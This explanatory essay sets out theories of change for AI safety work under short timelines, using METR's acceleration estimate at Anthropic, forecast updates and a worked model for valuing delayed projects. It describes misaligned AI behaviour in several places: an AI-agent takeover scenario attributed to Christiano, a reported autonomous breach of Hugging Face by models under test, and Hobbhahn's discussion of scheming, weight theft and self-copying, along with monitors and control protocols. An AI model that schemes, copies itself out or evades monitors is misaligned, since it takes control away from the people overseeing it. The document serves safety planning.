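# Theories of change for AI safety work when timelines are short

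## What a theory of change is, and how much time there may be

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The main worry is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, with aims that nobody has checked or can control. The field includes technical research, such as training a model to behave well and detecting when it does not, and work on laws, company rules and public understanding. The people who do and fund this work disagree about how long they have before AI transforms the world. The time available matters because some projects take much longer than others. A safety test of a new model can take weeks, a doctorate takes years, and a new research field may need a decade before anyone outside it uses the results.

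A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AI will reach a given level of capability. The usual level is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Someone with short timelines sees a substantial chance of transformative AI within about five years. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project should lead to a better outcome, including who must act on its results and by when. The term comes from philanthropy and development aid.

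Take a real project. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR may not put its purpose this way, but as a theory of change the project runs roughly like this:

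1. An outside group with access to internal data publishes an estimate of the speed-up (November 2026).
2. Anthropic's management, or a government, accepts the estimate and concludes that AI is closer to doing the research by itself than the company's public statements suggested (within weeks or a few months).
3. The company does something it would otherwise have put off, such as restricting what its internal AI systems may do unwatched, or delaying a model (the first half of 2027).
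4. Nobody hands the company's research to AI systems that might work against their makers. That closes one route to an AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems, and not people, end up in control of the world (before AI can do the research alone, which some forecasters now expect in 2027).

Only the first date is a fact. The others show when each later step would have to happen for the whole sequence to work, and any step could fail even if the ones before it succeed.

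In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a large speed-up of its research that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the company expressed less certainty in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

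In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic's public position therefore changed over six months of outside review. The third link, whether its conduct also changes, has a separate date.

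### Time until what?

The last step in that chain must come before AI can do the research alone. Other projects face other deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six things that people may have in mind when they ask how long is left, from the first system with some stated capability to the death of everyone. For choosing projects, four deadlines matter most:

- Automated AI research is the stage at which AI systems can do the work of an AI company's researchers without them.
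- Transformative AI, in the sense above, concerns effects on the world outside the laboratory.
- Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.
- The point of no return is the last moment at which human decisions can still change how things turn out. Mowshowitz expects the loss of that ability to be gradual, but still finds it useful to speak of a point.

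Different kinds of work have different deadlines. A method for checking the AI systems that will take over research must be in use by the time they take over, no matter how far off superintelligence is. Advice to governments on mass unemployment is needed by the time AI reaches the wider economy, which could be much later. A treaty must take effect before the point of no return, but it might still be in time after AI has begun to do most research. A proposal for training a particular model has a deadline too, because it is useless for that model once training ends.

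People disagree about how far apart these dates are. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI research is automated, because AIs that do research would build AIs that are better at it, a process called recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a project that misses the first deadline has little time left before the next. If the process runs into obstacles, the deadlines could be years apart.

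### What people have meant by "short"

In a 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the policy researcher Helen Toner described how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, which was long enough to prepare if people started at once. Long timelines meant no sign of human-level AI for at least 30 years, and perhaps not this century. By 2025, many of the best-known people with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as short.

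In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI surpassing its makers, that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks) within five years. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, November 2026) puts the median arrival date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development.

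The recent record does not support dismissing such forecasts as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Eighteen months is a short test, so the results are better evidence about the next year than about 2035.

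### What METR measured inside Anthropic

Most of the change in forecasts since then stems from METR's assessment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models).

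Their public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

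Much of this result depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself is less certain. It guessed a majority, "perhaps" 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

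Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a far larger boost to researchers. Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate *c*, and algorithms used to improve at rate *a*, then doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve at 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. If *c* is between 0.5*a* and *a*, this factor is 2.5 to 3, in line with Cotra's estimate. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

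Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and only labour grows, it must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The match is encouraging, but self-reports are poor evidence, and a different weight on experiments would change the answer a lot.

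METR's report lists several weaknesses in its figures. Other choices in the analysis give ratios anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, and nobody knows how well progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to messier work. The most serious weakness for an outside reader is that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public can check the benchmark trend in outline but must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

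The assessment also covers only Anthropic, and other developers may have sped up less or more.

### The forecasts after METR's report

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a level their scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a demanding version of automated AI research, defined as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

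They reached the first of these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of their speed-up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
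| Extend the growing speed-up that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from one company over one year. The group also acknowledges that in August even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and it has not settled why its model was wrong. After an error that large, the model's forecasts for the next year are uncertain in both directions.

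The group's forecasts also show how quickly such dates can move. In April 2025 its members named 2027 as the single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had barely changed. The November revision then closed most of the remaining gap with the April 2025 forecast in a single step.

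Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, spoke that month about a different milestone. In his scenario, as described in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it, copies itself outside the company, takes over internet infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months unless people act very quickly, and he wants companies to pause some of their work. He also stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. Someone can agree that a takeover within a year is plausible and still think it probably won't happen in that time.

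Mowshowitz also writes that there is very little time, and puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows things down, Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see it by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz considers passing the point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely.

### Grounds for expecting longer

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first largely endorsing METR's findings on the automation of AI research, then growing uneasy about the conclusions others drew from them. People with long timelines have usually accepted that AI might automate AI research. They have doubted that this would lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because progress in other fields needs data that an AI company cannot produce by itself. METR's report has no evidence on that second step, so it gives them no reason to change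 their minds about superintelligence. The report does bear on when AI research might be automated, and a project that must be ready by then gains no time from this argument.

Tadepalli's other point would move both dates later. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks an increase in experiment compute is a likely driver. To the extent that it is, the speed-up came from hardware, and better AI would not automatically compound it.

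Some forecasters have put the milestones much later. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. Ord argues that the interval should be this wide because well-informed people with different expertise have disagreed for years, and most of them are individually unsure. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval at the time, for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, with a median of 2030.

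Ord's figures predate METR's assessment by eight months, and evidence of that kind should shift probability towards the near years. It should affect the far end of his interval less, because that end depends on the chance that some obstacle, perhaps the one Tadepalli describes, delays AI after it has learned to do AI research.

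## How to value a project that may finish too late

The disagreement over timelines should matter more when choosing some projects than others, and a short calculation can quantify how much it matters for each.

The simplest way to value such a project is to multiply the good it would do if its results came into use early enough by the probability that people will be using them before the deadline that matters for the project. That probability depends on the whole lead time, from the start of work to the first effect on what AI developers or governments do. If a paper takes one year to write and two more to influence anybody, its lead time is three years.

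### What a delay costs

To turn a forecast into a chance of being in time, assume that AI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AI has still not arrived after *d* years is

2^(−*d*/*m*)

If the chance is the same every year, a median of two years corresponds to a chance of about 29% a year, and a median of 12 years to just under 6%. Both medians are close to real forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a range for the probability of expert-beating AI before 2028, and the low end, 35%, implies a median of a little under two years on the same assumption. Toby Ord's median was 12 years away.

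A five-year delay leaves 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of a project's value with the two-year median, and about 75% with the 12-year median. The break-even multiplier, which is 1 divided by that fraction, is how many times as valuable a slow project must be to match one that takes effect at once. For a five-year delay, it is 5.7 with the two-year median and 1.3 with the 12-year median.

| Extra delay | Median 2 years | Median 4 years | Median 12 years |
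|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 32 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

At a constant rate, only the difference in lead time matters, so the table can also be used to compare two slow projects. With a two-year median, an eight-year project must be worth 5.7 times as much as a three-year one, if both finish in time, to be an equally good choice.

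The multipliers can be used to check general advice. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) recommends heavily discounting plans that rely on several years of work, and argues that even a 30% chance of very advanced AI within four years could make short timelines a top priority. That chance implies a median of nearly eight years, so a five-year plan keeps 64% of its value and needs to be only 1.6 times as good as an immediate one. A heavy discount makes sense for someone with a much shorter median. For others, it depends on LintzA's other argument, that preparing for short timelines often sacrifices little if timelines turn out to be long.

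The calculations so far assume that a late project is worth nothing, which is usually too harsh. If a late result keeps 20% of its value, the project with a five-year delay and a two-year median timeline has an expected value of 34% of its full value instead of 18%, and the break-even multiplier falls from 5.7 to 2.9.

### Success and adoption

The calculation should also include the chance that the project finds what it is looking for and the chance that someone who matters adopts the result. Even completion is far from certain. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* found that, of the 185 medical projects that got under way, investigators had completed 65% and stopped 19% early, and the rest were still running.

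The three projects in this example are invented and have the same total cost. The first is a test of whether a model sabotages safety research when asked to help with it. The second is a monitor that watches AI agents at work inside a company. The third is a theory of how goals form in neural networks. The values are in arbitrary points.

| Project | Lead time | Value if it works and people use it | Chance of success | Chance of adoption | Expected value if in time |
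|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 year | 10 | 90% | 60% | 5.4 |
| Monitor | 3 years | 30 | 60% | 50% | 9 |
| Theory | 7 years | 200 | 25% | 40% | 20 |

Multiplying each project's value by its chance of finishing in time makes the test worth 3.8, the monitor 3.2 and the theory 1.8 with a two-year median. With a 12-year median, the order reverses, and the theory is worth 13.3, the monitor 7.6 and the test 5.1. The test is the best choice if the median is below 2.7 years, the monitor if it is between 2.7 and 3.5 years, and the theory if it is longer.

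These results depend heavily on numbers unrelated to timelines. If the theory's chance of success is 10% rather than 25%, its expected value falls to 8, below the monitor's 9. Since the theory also finishes later than the monitor, no timeline could then make it the best choice. Two people who think they disagree about when AI will arrive may instead disagree about whether the theory would work.

The chance that a project is ready in time should be multiplied by the chance that someone adopts the result *given* that it is ready in time, because the two may be connected. A company racing to finish a model has less staff time for an outsider's monitor, so adoption may be least likely when time is short. A frightening incident could make adoption more likely.

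### Schedule overrun

Projects tend to finish later than planned. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* (Shadbolt, Naufal and colleagues, 2023) compared the original plans of 2,542 randomised surgical trials with what happened. About one in five finished on time, and researchers abandoned 21.5%. Trials that finished late took a median of 67% longer than planned. Industry-sponsored trials finished on time no more often than others, though their delays were shorter.

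Software projects are a closer comparison for most technical AI safety work, because neither has to recruit patients. In a review of earlier research, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) describes 106 software projects at one company that took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst overran by close to 700%. The same review cites surveys of managers that reported average schedule overruns of only 22% or 23%. The managers may remember their overruns as smaller than they were, or that one company may have estimated badly.

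Other research also has a mixed record of finishing on time. *Challenges in the execution of public health research* covers an Indian grant scheme in which all but one of the fellows asked for more time, usually six months on a grant of about two years. But 53% of the 73 British trials in *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials* needed no extension.

A planner can use such records by comparing the new project with a reference class of similar past ones. The planner sorts the past projects by overrun and finds the overrun that a chosen share of them stayed within. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), 80% of projects overran their schedules by no more than 100%, so a planner who wanted to be 80% sure of a date would double the estimated duration.

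If the three invented projects each overrun by two-thirds, a figure between those from the managers' surveys and the software company's record, their lead times become 1.7, 5 and 11.7 years. With the two-year median, the monitor's value halves from 3.2 to 1.6 and the theory's falls from 1.8 to 0.35. With the 12-year median, the theory's value falls by less than a quarter, from 13.3 to 10.2. Lengthening every schedule by two-thirds has the same effect as dividing the time until AI arrives by five-thirds, so someone with a five-year median should treat planned dates as if the median were three years.

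Because overruns vary, calculating a project's chance of finishing in time from its average finishing date gives the wrong answer. Suppose a project has even odds of taking three years or nine, and the median timeline is two years. Its chance of being in time is 35% if it takes three years and 4% if it takes nine. The average is about 20%, most of it from the three-year case, whereas a calculation using the average duration of six years would give 12.5%.

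### Results that come early

Many slow projects produce something useful along the way. People often count doctorates as pure delay, but Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, points out that students do research while they study. Lawsen's examples include an influential paper by Collin Burns, then in the second year of a doctorate. An estimate of a project's value can include such results by valuing each one separately, according to the date it arrives, and adding the values together.

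Suppose a third of the monitor's expected value comes from a prototype planned for the end of the first year, and a tenth of the theory's expected value comes from a paper planned for the end of the second year. Both take two-thirds longer than planned, like everything else in this example.

| Project | 2-year median, as planned | 2-year median, with overruns and early results | 12-year median, as planned | 12-year median, with overruns and early results |
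|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Monitor | 3.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Theory | 1.8 | 0.95 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

When time is short, the prototype makes the monitor almost as valuable as the test. The theory project's early paper is only a tenth of what the project could achieve, but it supplies two-thirds of the project's expected value when the median timeline is two years. A researcher with a slow project and short timelines may gain more by producing one usable result early than by speeding up the whole project.

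Someone unsure which of the two forecasts to believe should average each project's value under them, not average the forecasts' medians. At even odds, the theory scores 5.9, the monitor 5.0 and the test 4.0. The theory leads until the short forecast gets about two-thirds of the weight. The monitor then leads until about 89%, and the test leads above that. These results depend on the theory's assumed value of 200, which is the least certain number in the comparison.

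### A weight for leverage

The last factor is leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering leverage alongside each timeline's probability. The leverage weight applies to the date when AI arrives, regardless of when the work is done.

The effect of weighting short timelines more heavily depends on the forecast. Suppose effort counts three times as much if AI arrives within five years. If the median forecast for AI's arrival is 12 years away, the theory still ranks first with this weight. If the median is six years, the theory leads narrowly without the weight, scoring 6.0 against 5.8 for the monitor and 4.5 for the test. With the weight, the theory scores 6.5 and falls to last, behind the monitor at 7.4 and the test at 7.3.

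tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, takes one career decision through similar stages. A two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027 would make someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie between seven years of work and five years at 1.4 times the effect. When tlevin replaces the single date with a spread of dates, the degree narrowly wins.

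The essay then estimates when people will make the most important decisions, using rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Leaving out the later years, when the degree makes no difference, the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, against 60 for starting work at once. tlevin then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of those after 2036 by three. After rescaling to 100%, the degree scores about 60, against 87 for starting at once.

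The leverage weights made the largest difference of all the changes, but they also have the weakest support. They come from survey answers to a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. A proposal that comes out ahead only with such a weight should also include the result without it.

### Fixed dates and quick projects

Forecasts usually rise to a peak and then trail off over decades, a shape that a constant yearly chance cannot reproduce. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, for example, had a median four years away but left a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. A constant rate with the same median leaves 10% after 13 years, so it undervalues very slow projects. It can also undervalue very quick ones, because it makes AI as likely to arrive next month as in any later month. The formula is only a guide, and anyone with a full forecast can read the chance of a project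 finishing in time directly from it.

The value of a delayed project depends on the whole forecast, but people commonly treat the median as a fixed date. In March 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence, which would make a six-year doctorate worthless if read as a date. Lawsen used the whole forecast, which gave a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it had already happened. Delayed work would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value (the constant-rate formula gives about 40%), and a doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would be worth the wait. In a reply to Lawsen, Tristan Cook accepted the point about medians but objected that shorter timelines should still mean fewer doctorates. Both points are consistent with the formula, because a doctorate can still be worth the delay for people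 it would help a great deal, but shorter timelines raise the multiplier it must provide, so fewer people should do one.

The mistake can also make a project look safer than it is. If the median timeline is four years and the hazard rate is constant, a three-year project has a 40% chance of finishing too late, even though it would finish a year before the median.

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without the crucial events. This standard is sensible for everything people are doing about AI, taken together. But a single project can fail it and still deserve funding, because other projects can cover the cases in which it finishes too late.

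Another mistake is to reward speed for its own sake. Suppose a commentary on a draft law takes three months and has an expected value of 1 point. With a two-year median, it is 92% likely to be in time, so it is worth 0.92, slightly less than the theory even after its overruns. A reviewer who considers only when a project will finish would choose the commentary. Ordinary projects can also finish on time without being useful. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner, who co-wrote a book on large projects, reports that 8.5% of them came in on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits they had promised.

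### Questions to put to a proposal

A reviewer can ask who must act before asking for numbers. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* tells students to work out who needs to behave differently and how their research could influence those people. The answer should be specific enough to attach a probability to, such as "the people at Anthropic who decide what its agents may do without supervision" rather than "policymakers". *Theory of change*, a guide to planning charities, recommends working backwards from the intended effect and asking why each step should cause the next and how it might fail. *Theories of Change* adds that planners should state their main assumptions and how confident they are in each, which would supply most of the probabilities in the formula.

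Researchers may object that they do not yet know what they will find. The Agile Initiative, an Oxford programme of short research projects, accepts this in its guidance but holds that writing down the hoped-for change still makes the assumptions clearer. A more basic objection comes from a commenter on *Are you working on a research agenda?*, who concluded after looking into evidence-based policy that people overrate tailoring research to decision-makers, and that foundational work often has its effect indirectly. In that case, the people who must act may be another group of researchers, and the lead time must include their work too.

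The next consideration is the project's slowest step, which may have little to do with research. *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain* describes a trial that started 12 months late because of approvals and arguments over costs. Adding an attractive front cover to an already approved questionnaire took more than four months. An AI safety project may similarly have to wait for access to a company's models or for a signature from its lawyers, and hiring more researchers will not shorten the wait. The project's leader should start on that step first.

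The proposal should also state the last date by which its results would be useful. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that we should plan around the point of no return, which could come years before the usual milestones. A particular project's deadline may be earlier still. If a company intends to hand its research to AI at the end of 2027 and needs six months to install a monitor, the monitor's designers must finish by mid-2027.

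The value of a project also depends on what remains if the money or time runs out halfway. A half-finished monitoring project might leave a prototype and test cases that others can use, while half a proof may leave only what the people working on it learned. Sometimes the team can reorder the work so that the usable part comes first.

Finally, it helps to decide in advance which early result would justify stopping, because researchers are bad at deciding this as they go. The abandoned trials that Shadbolt and colleagues studied had typically recruited 7% of the patients they needed after more than two years, and most continued past their planned end date before anyone stopped them. The monitor's designers might agree to stop if, after a year, their prototype misses more than half of the sabotage they planted for it to find. Lawsen points out that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting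 into one, so a slow project can keep some flexibility if timelines shorten, unless they shorten because the AI has already arrived.

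## The case for work that pays off within a few years

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years has a clear reason to prefer projects that finish sooner. In January 2025, two people published detailed advice based on this preference. Alex Lintz, who works on AI policy in the United States and posts as LintzA, wrote for anyone choosing a job or a strategy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months.

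Lintz judges present work by whether the person doing it can explain how it will matter within the next few years, and so heavily discounts slower plans. Lintz thinks short timelines could deserve top priority even at a 30% chance, partly because those scenarios would happen first.

In a reply to Lintz, Patrick Hoang objected that a long plan should be discounted by no more than the chance that it pays off too late. Hoang thinks the better reason to drop some long plans is that nobody could carry them out. A five-year career plan is slow but feasible, whereas governments working at their usual speed may be unable to deliver Lintz's example, the strongest grade of security for AI models.

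### How Lintz's advice has aged

Lintz gave public communication a higher priority. AI risk had largely dropped out of mainstream coverage during 2024, and he recommended demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour, stories about how things could go wrong, and a mass movement. His judgement that people could be persuaded to listen looks sound. In September 2026 the business magazine *Fortune* covered safety researchers' alarm about the internal design of a single OpenAI model, in Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), and at the end of the month Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee. It is less clear how much of this attention was due to campaigners. Some of it followed events they had not arranged, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models carried out the breach autonomously during safety testing, according to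 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

The breach also counts against one of Lintz's predictions. He expected fewer "warning shots", incidents that alarm people before something worse happens, because he thought companies would keep their best models for internal use. This breach arose from internal testing, yet it was in the news the following week. His related advice, that rules should cover internal use as well as public release, has held up better. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

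Lintz lowered the priority of work with the UK and the EU because he thought the Trump administration would take little inspiration from European regulation. A commenter, zdgroff, argued that work with the EU matters more if the United States does not regulate, because European rules may then be the only ones. Lintz also overlooked that the UK can have influence without Washington copying its laws. AISI tests leading American models before release, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it offered to work with companies on shared practices that could later become formal standards. It does not seek to impose these practices, so the offer's effect depends on companies' willingness to take part.

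His most disputed recommendation was to get a job in a leading AI company, because outsiders would soon lack access to the models that mattered. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, thought the previous year had given evidence against this, because publicly available models had moved closer to the best ones and researchers inside the companies mostly had worse conditions for research than those outside. He still saw value in having safety-minded staff there when dangerous systems arrive. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, saw no path from such a job to safer AI and guessed, without data, that companies would win over at least nine in ten of the people who tried. Another commenter, OscarD, also without data, answered that many people who took well-paid jobs in order to donate had kept their values, though an AI company's plans might conflict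 with those values more directly.

Outside evaluators can now work inside a company for a few weeks or months, as METR did at Anthropic, and see internal data without joining the staff. Lintz did not mention this route. Hobbhahn has also taken up the idea, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026). But the company sets the terms, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Lintz expected outsiders to know less about the state of AI, and this has partly come true.

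Lintz also wanted safety organisations to adopt AI tools quickly. Fifteen months later, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2026) was still urging funders to back projects that could each turn $100 million or more of computing into safety work. Hobbhahn also called funders' spending over the previous five years far too conservative. The advice still looks right, but funders have been slow to follow it.

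### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Lintz's post helps people choose among projects, but it does not say what those projects must achieve between them. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, tried to work that out, starting from his own median timeline:

| Year | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Reliably complete machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours |
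| 2026 | Reliably complete eight-hour tasks, and sometimes produce research good enough for a leading conference |
| 2027 | Replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability |
| 2028 | Work as 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers inside AI companies |
| 2029 | Fully automate more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, including physical ones |
| 2030 | Act with superhuman general ability in every part of society, in billions of copies |

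Hobbhahn thinks this timeline requires a plan if it has more than a 10% chance of being right, so even a reader who finds it too fast may need one. Its entry for 2027 is close to what Lifland and colleagues now forecast.

Hobbhahn wants at least two conditions met by the time AI can replace a top researcher. One is that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. He asks for at least the fourth of five security levels set out by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself out of the company, its makers can no longer ensure that anyone applies their safety measures. The condition also includes protecting secret algorithms and preventing insiders from retraining the model without authorisation.

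The other condition is that the first AI to speed up safety research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The condition still holds if the AI schemes but people catch it or block its plans.

If both conditions hold, the company can put the AI to work on safety. Hobbhahn imagines it doing a century's worth of human safety research in under a year, and the company using the results to make the next system safe. The case for near-term work depends mainly on this step, because the methods people develop now only have to work until the first trustworthy AI researcher can take over. They don't have to withstand superintelligence, so a crude monitor might be enough.

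In his plan, Hobbhahn deliberately assumes no breakthrough in the science of AI safety, only better versions of the tools people had in early 2025. He also assumes no major treaty, no large new law in the United States or Britain, no change in the basic design of AI models and no company willing to stop racing.

He sorts the work into two layers. The first contains what he thinks any acceptable plan must include:

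- Companies keep their models' written reasoning readable and true to what the models actually compute. They should accept up to twice the cost for ordinary uses and five times for high-stakes ones, and put less effort into designs that remove the written reasoning.
- Monitors check both the reasoning and the actions. A smaller, faster model can do this, and so can probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and cost so little that a company could run thousands at once.
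- Control methods make it safe to use a model even if it is scheming. They become the main defence if the reasoning stops being readable.
- Researchers learn much more about when and why models scheme, for instance by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it.
- Tests show whether the monitoring and control work. Hobbhahn guesses that building these tests takes at least as much effort as inventing the methods.
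- Security is high, with the most urgent measures first, because the full list for RAND's top level is probably impossible within two or three years.

The second layer includes better training methods, more openness about companies' safety plans, and a safety culture so strict that Hobbhahn thought only militaries might have one. He doubted that companies could become that strict in time.

It also includes fundamental research on interpretability and on how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check. Hobbhahn wants this research to continue, but thinks working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short. He did not expect any of these methods to become reliable enough in two or three years to serve as a main defence, though they could support other defences. Some of the effort should therefore shift towards practical uses. For example, a team might train an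 interpretability tool on its company's best model and try to use it to build the best possible detector of bad behaviour. Some interpretability teams have since moved in this direction. Hobbhahn also tentatively suggests that researchers might do almost nothing but conceptual work for a while and write 100 project proposals for AI researchers to carry out later.

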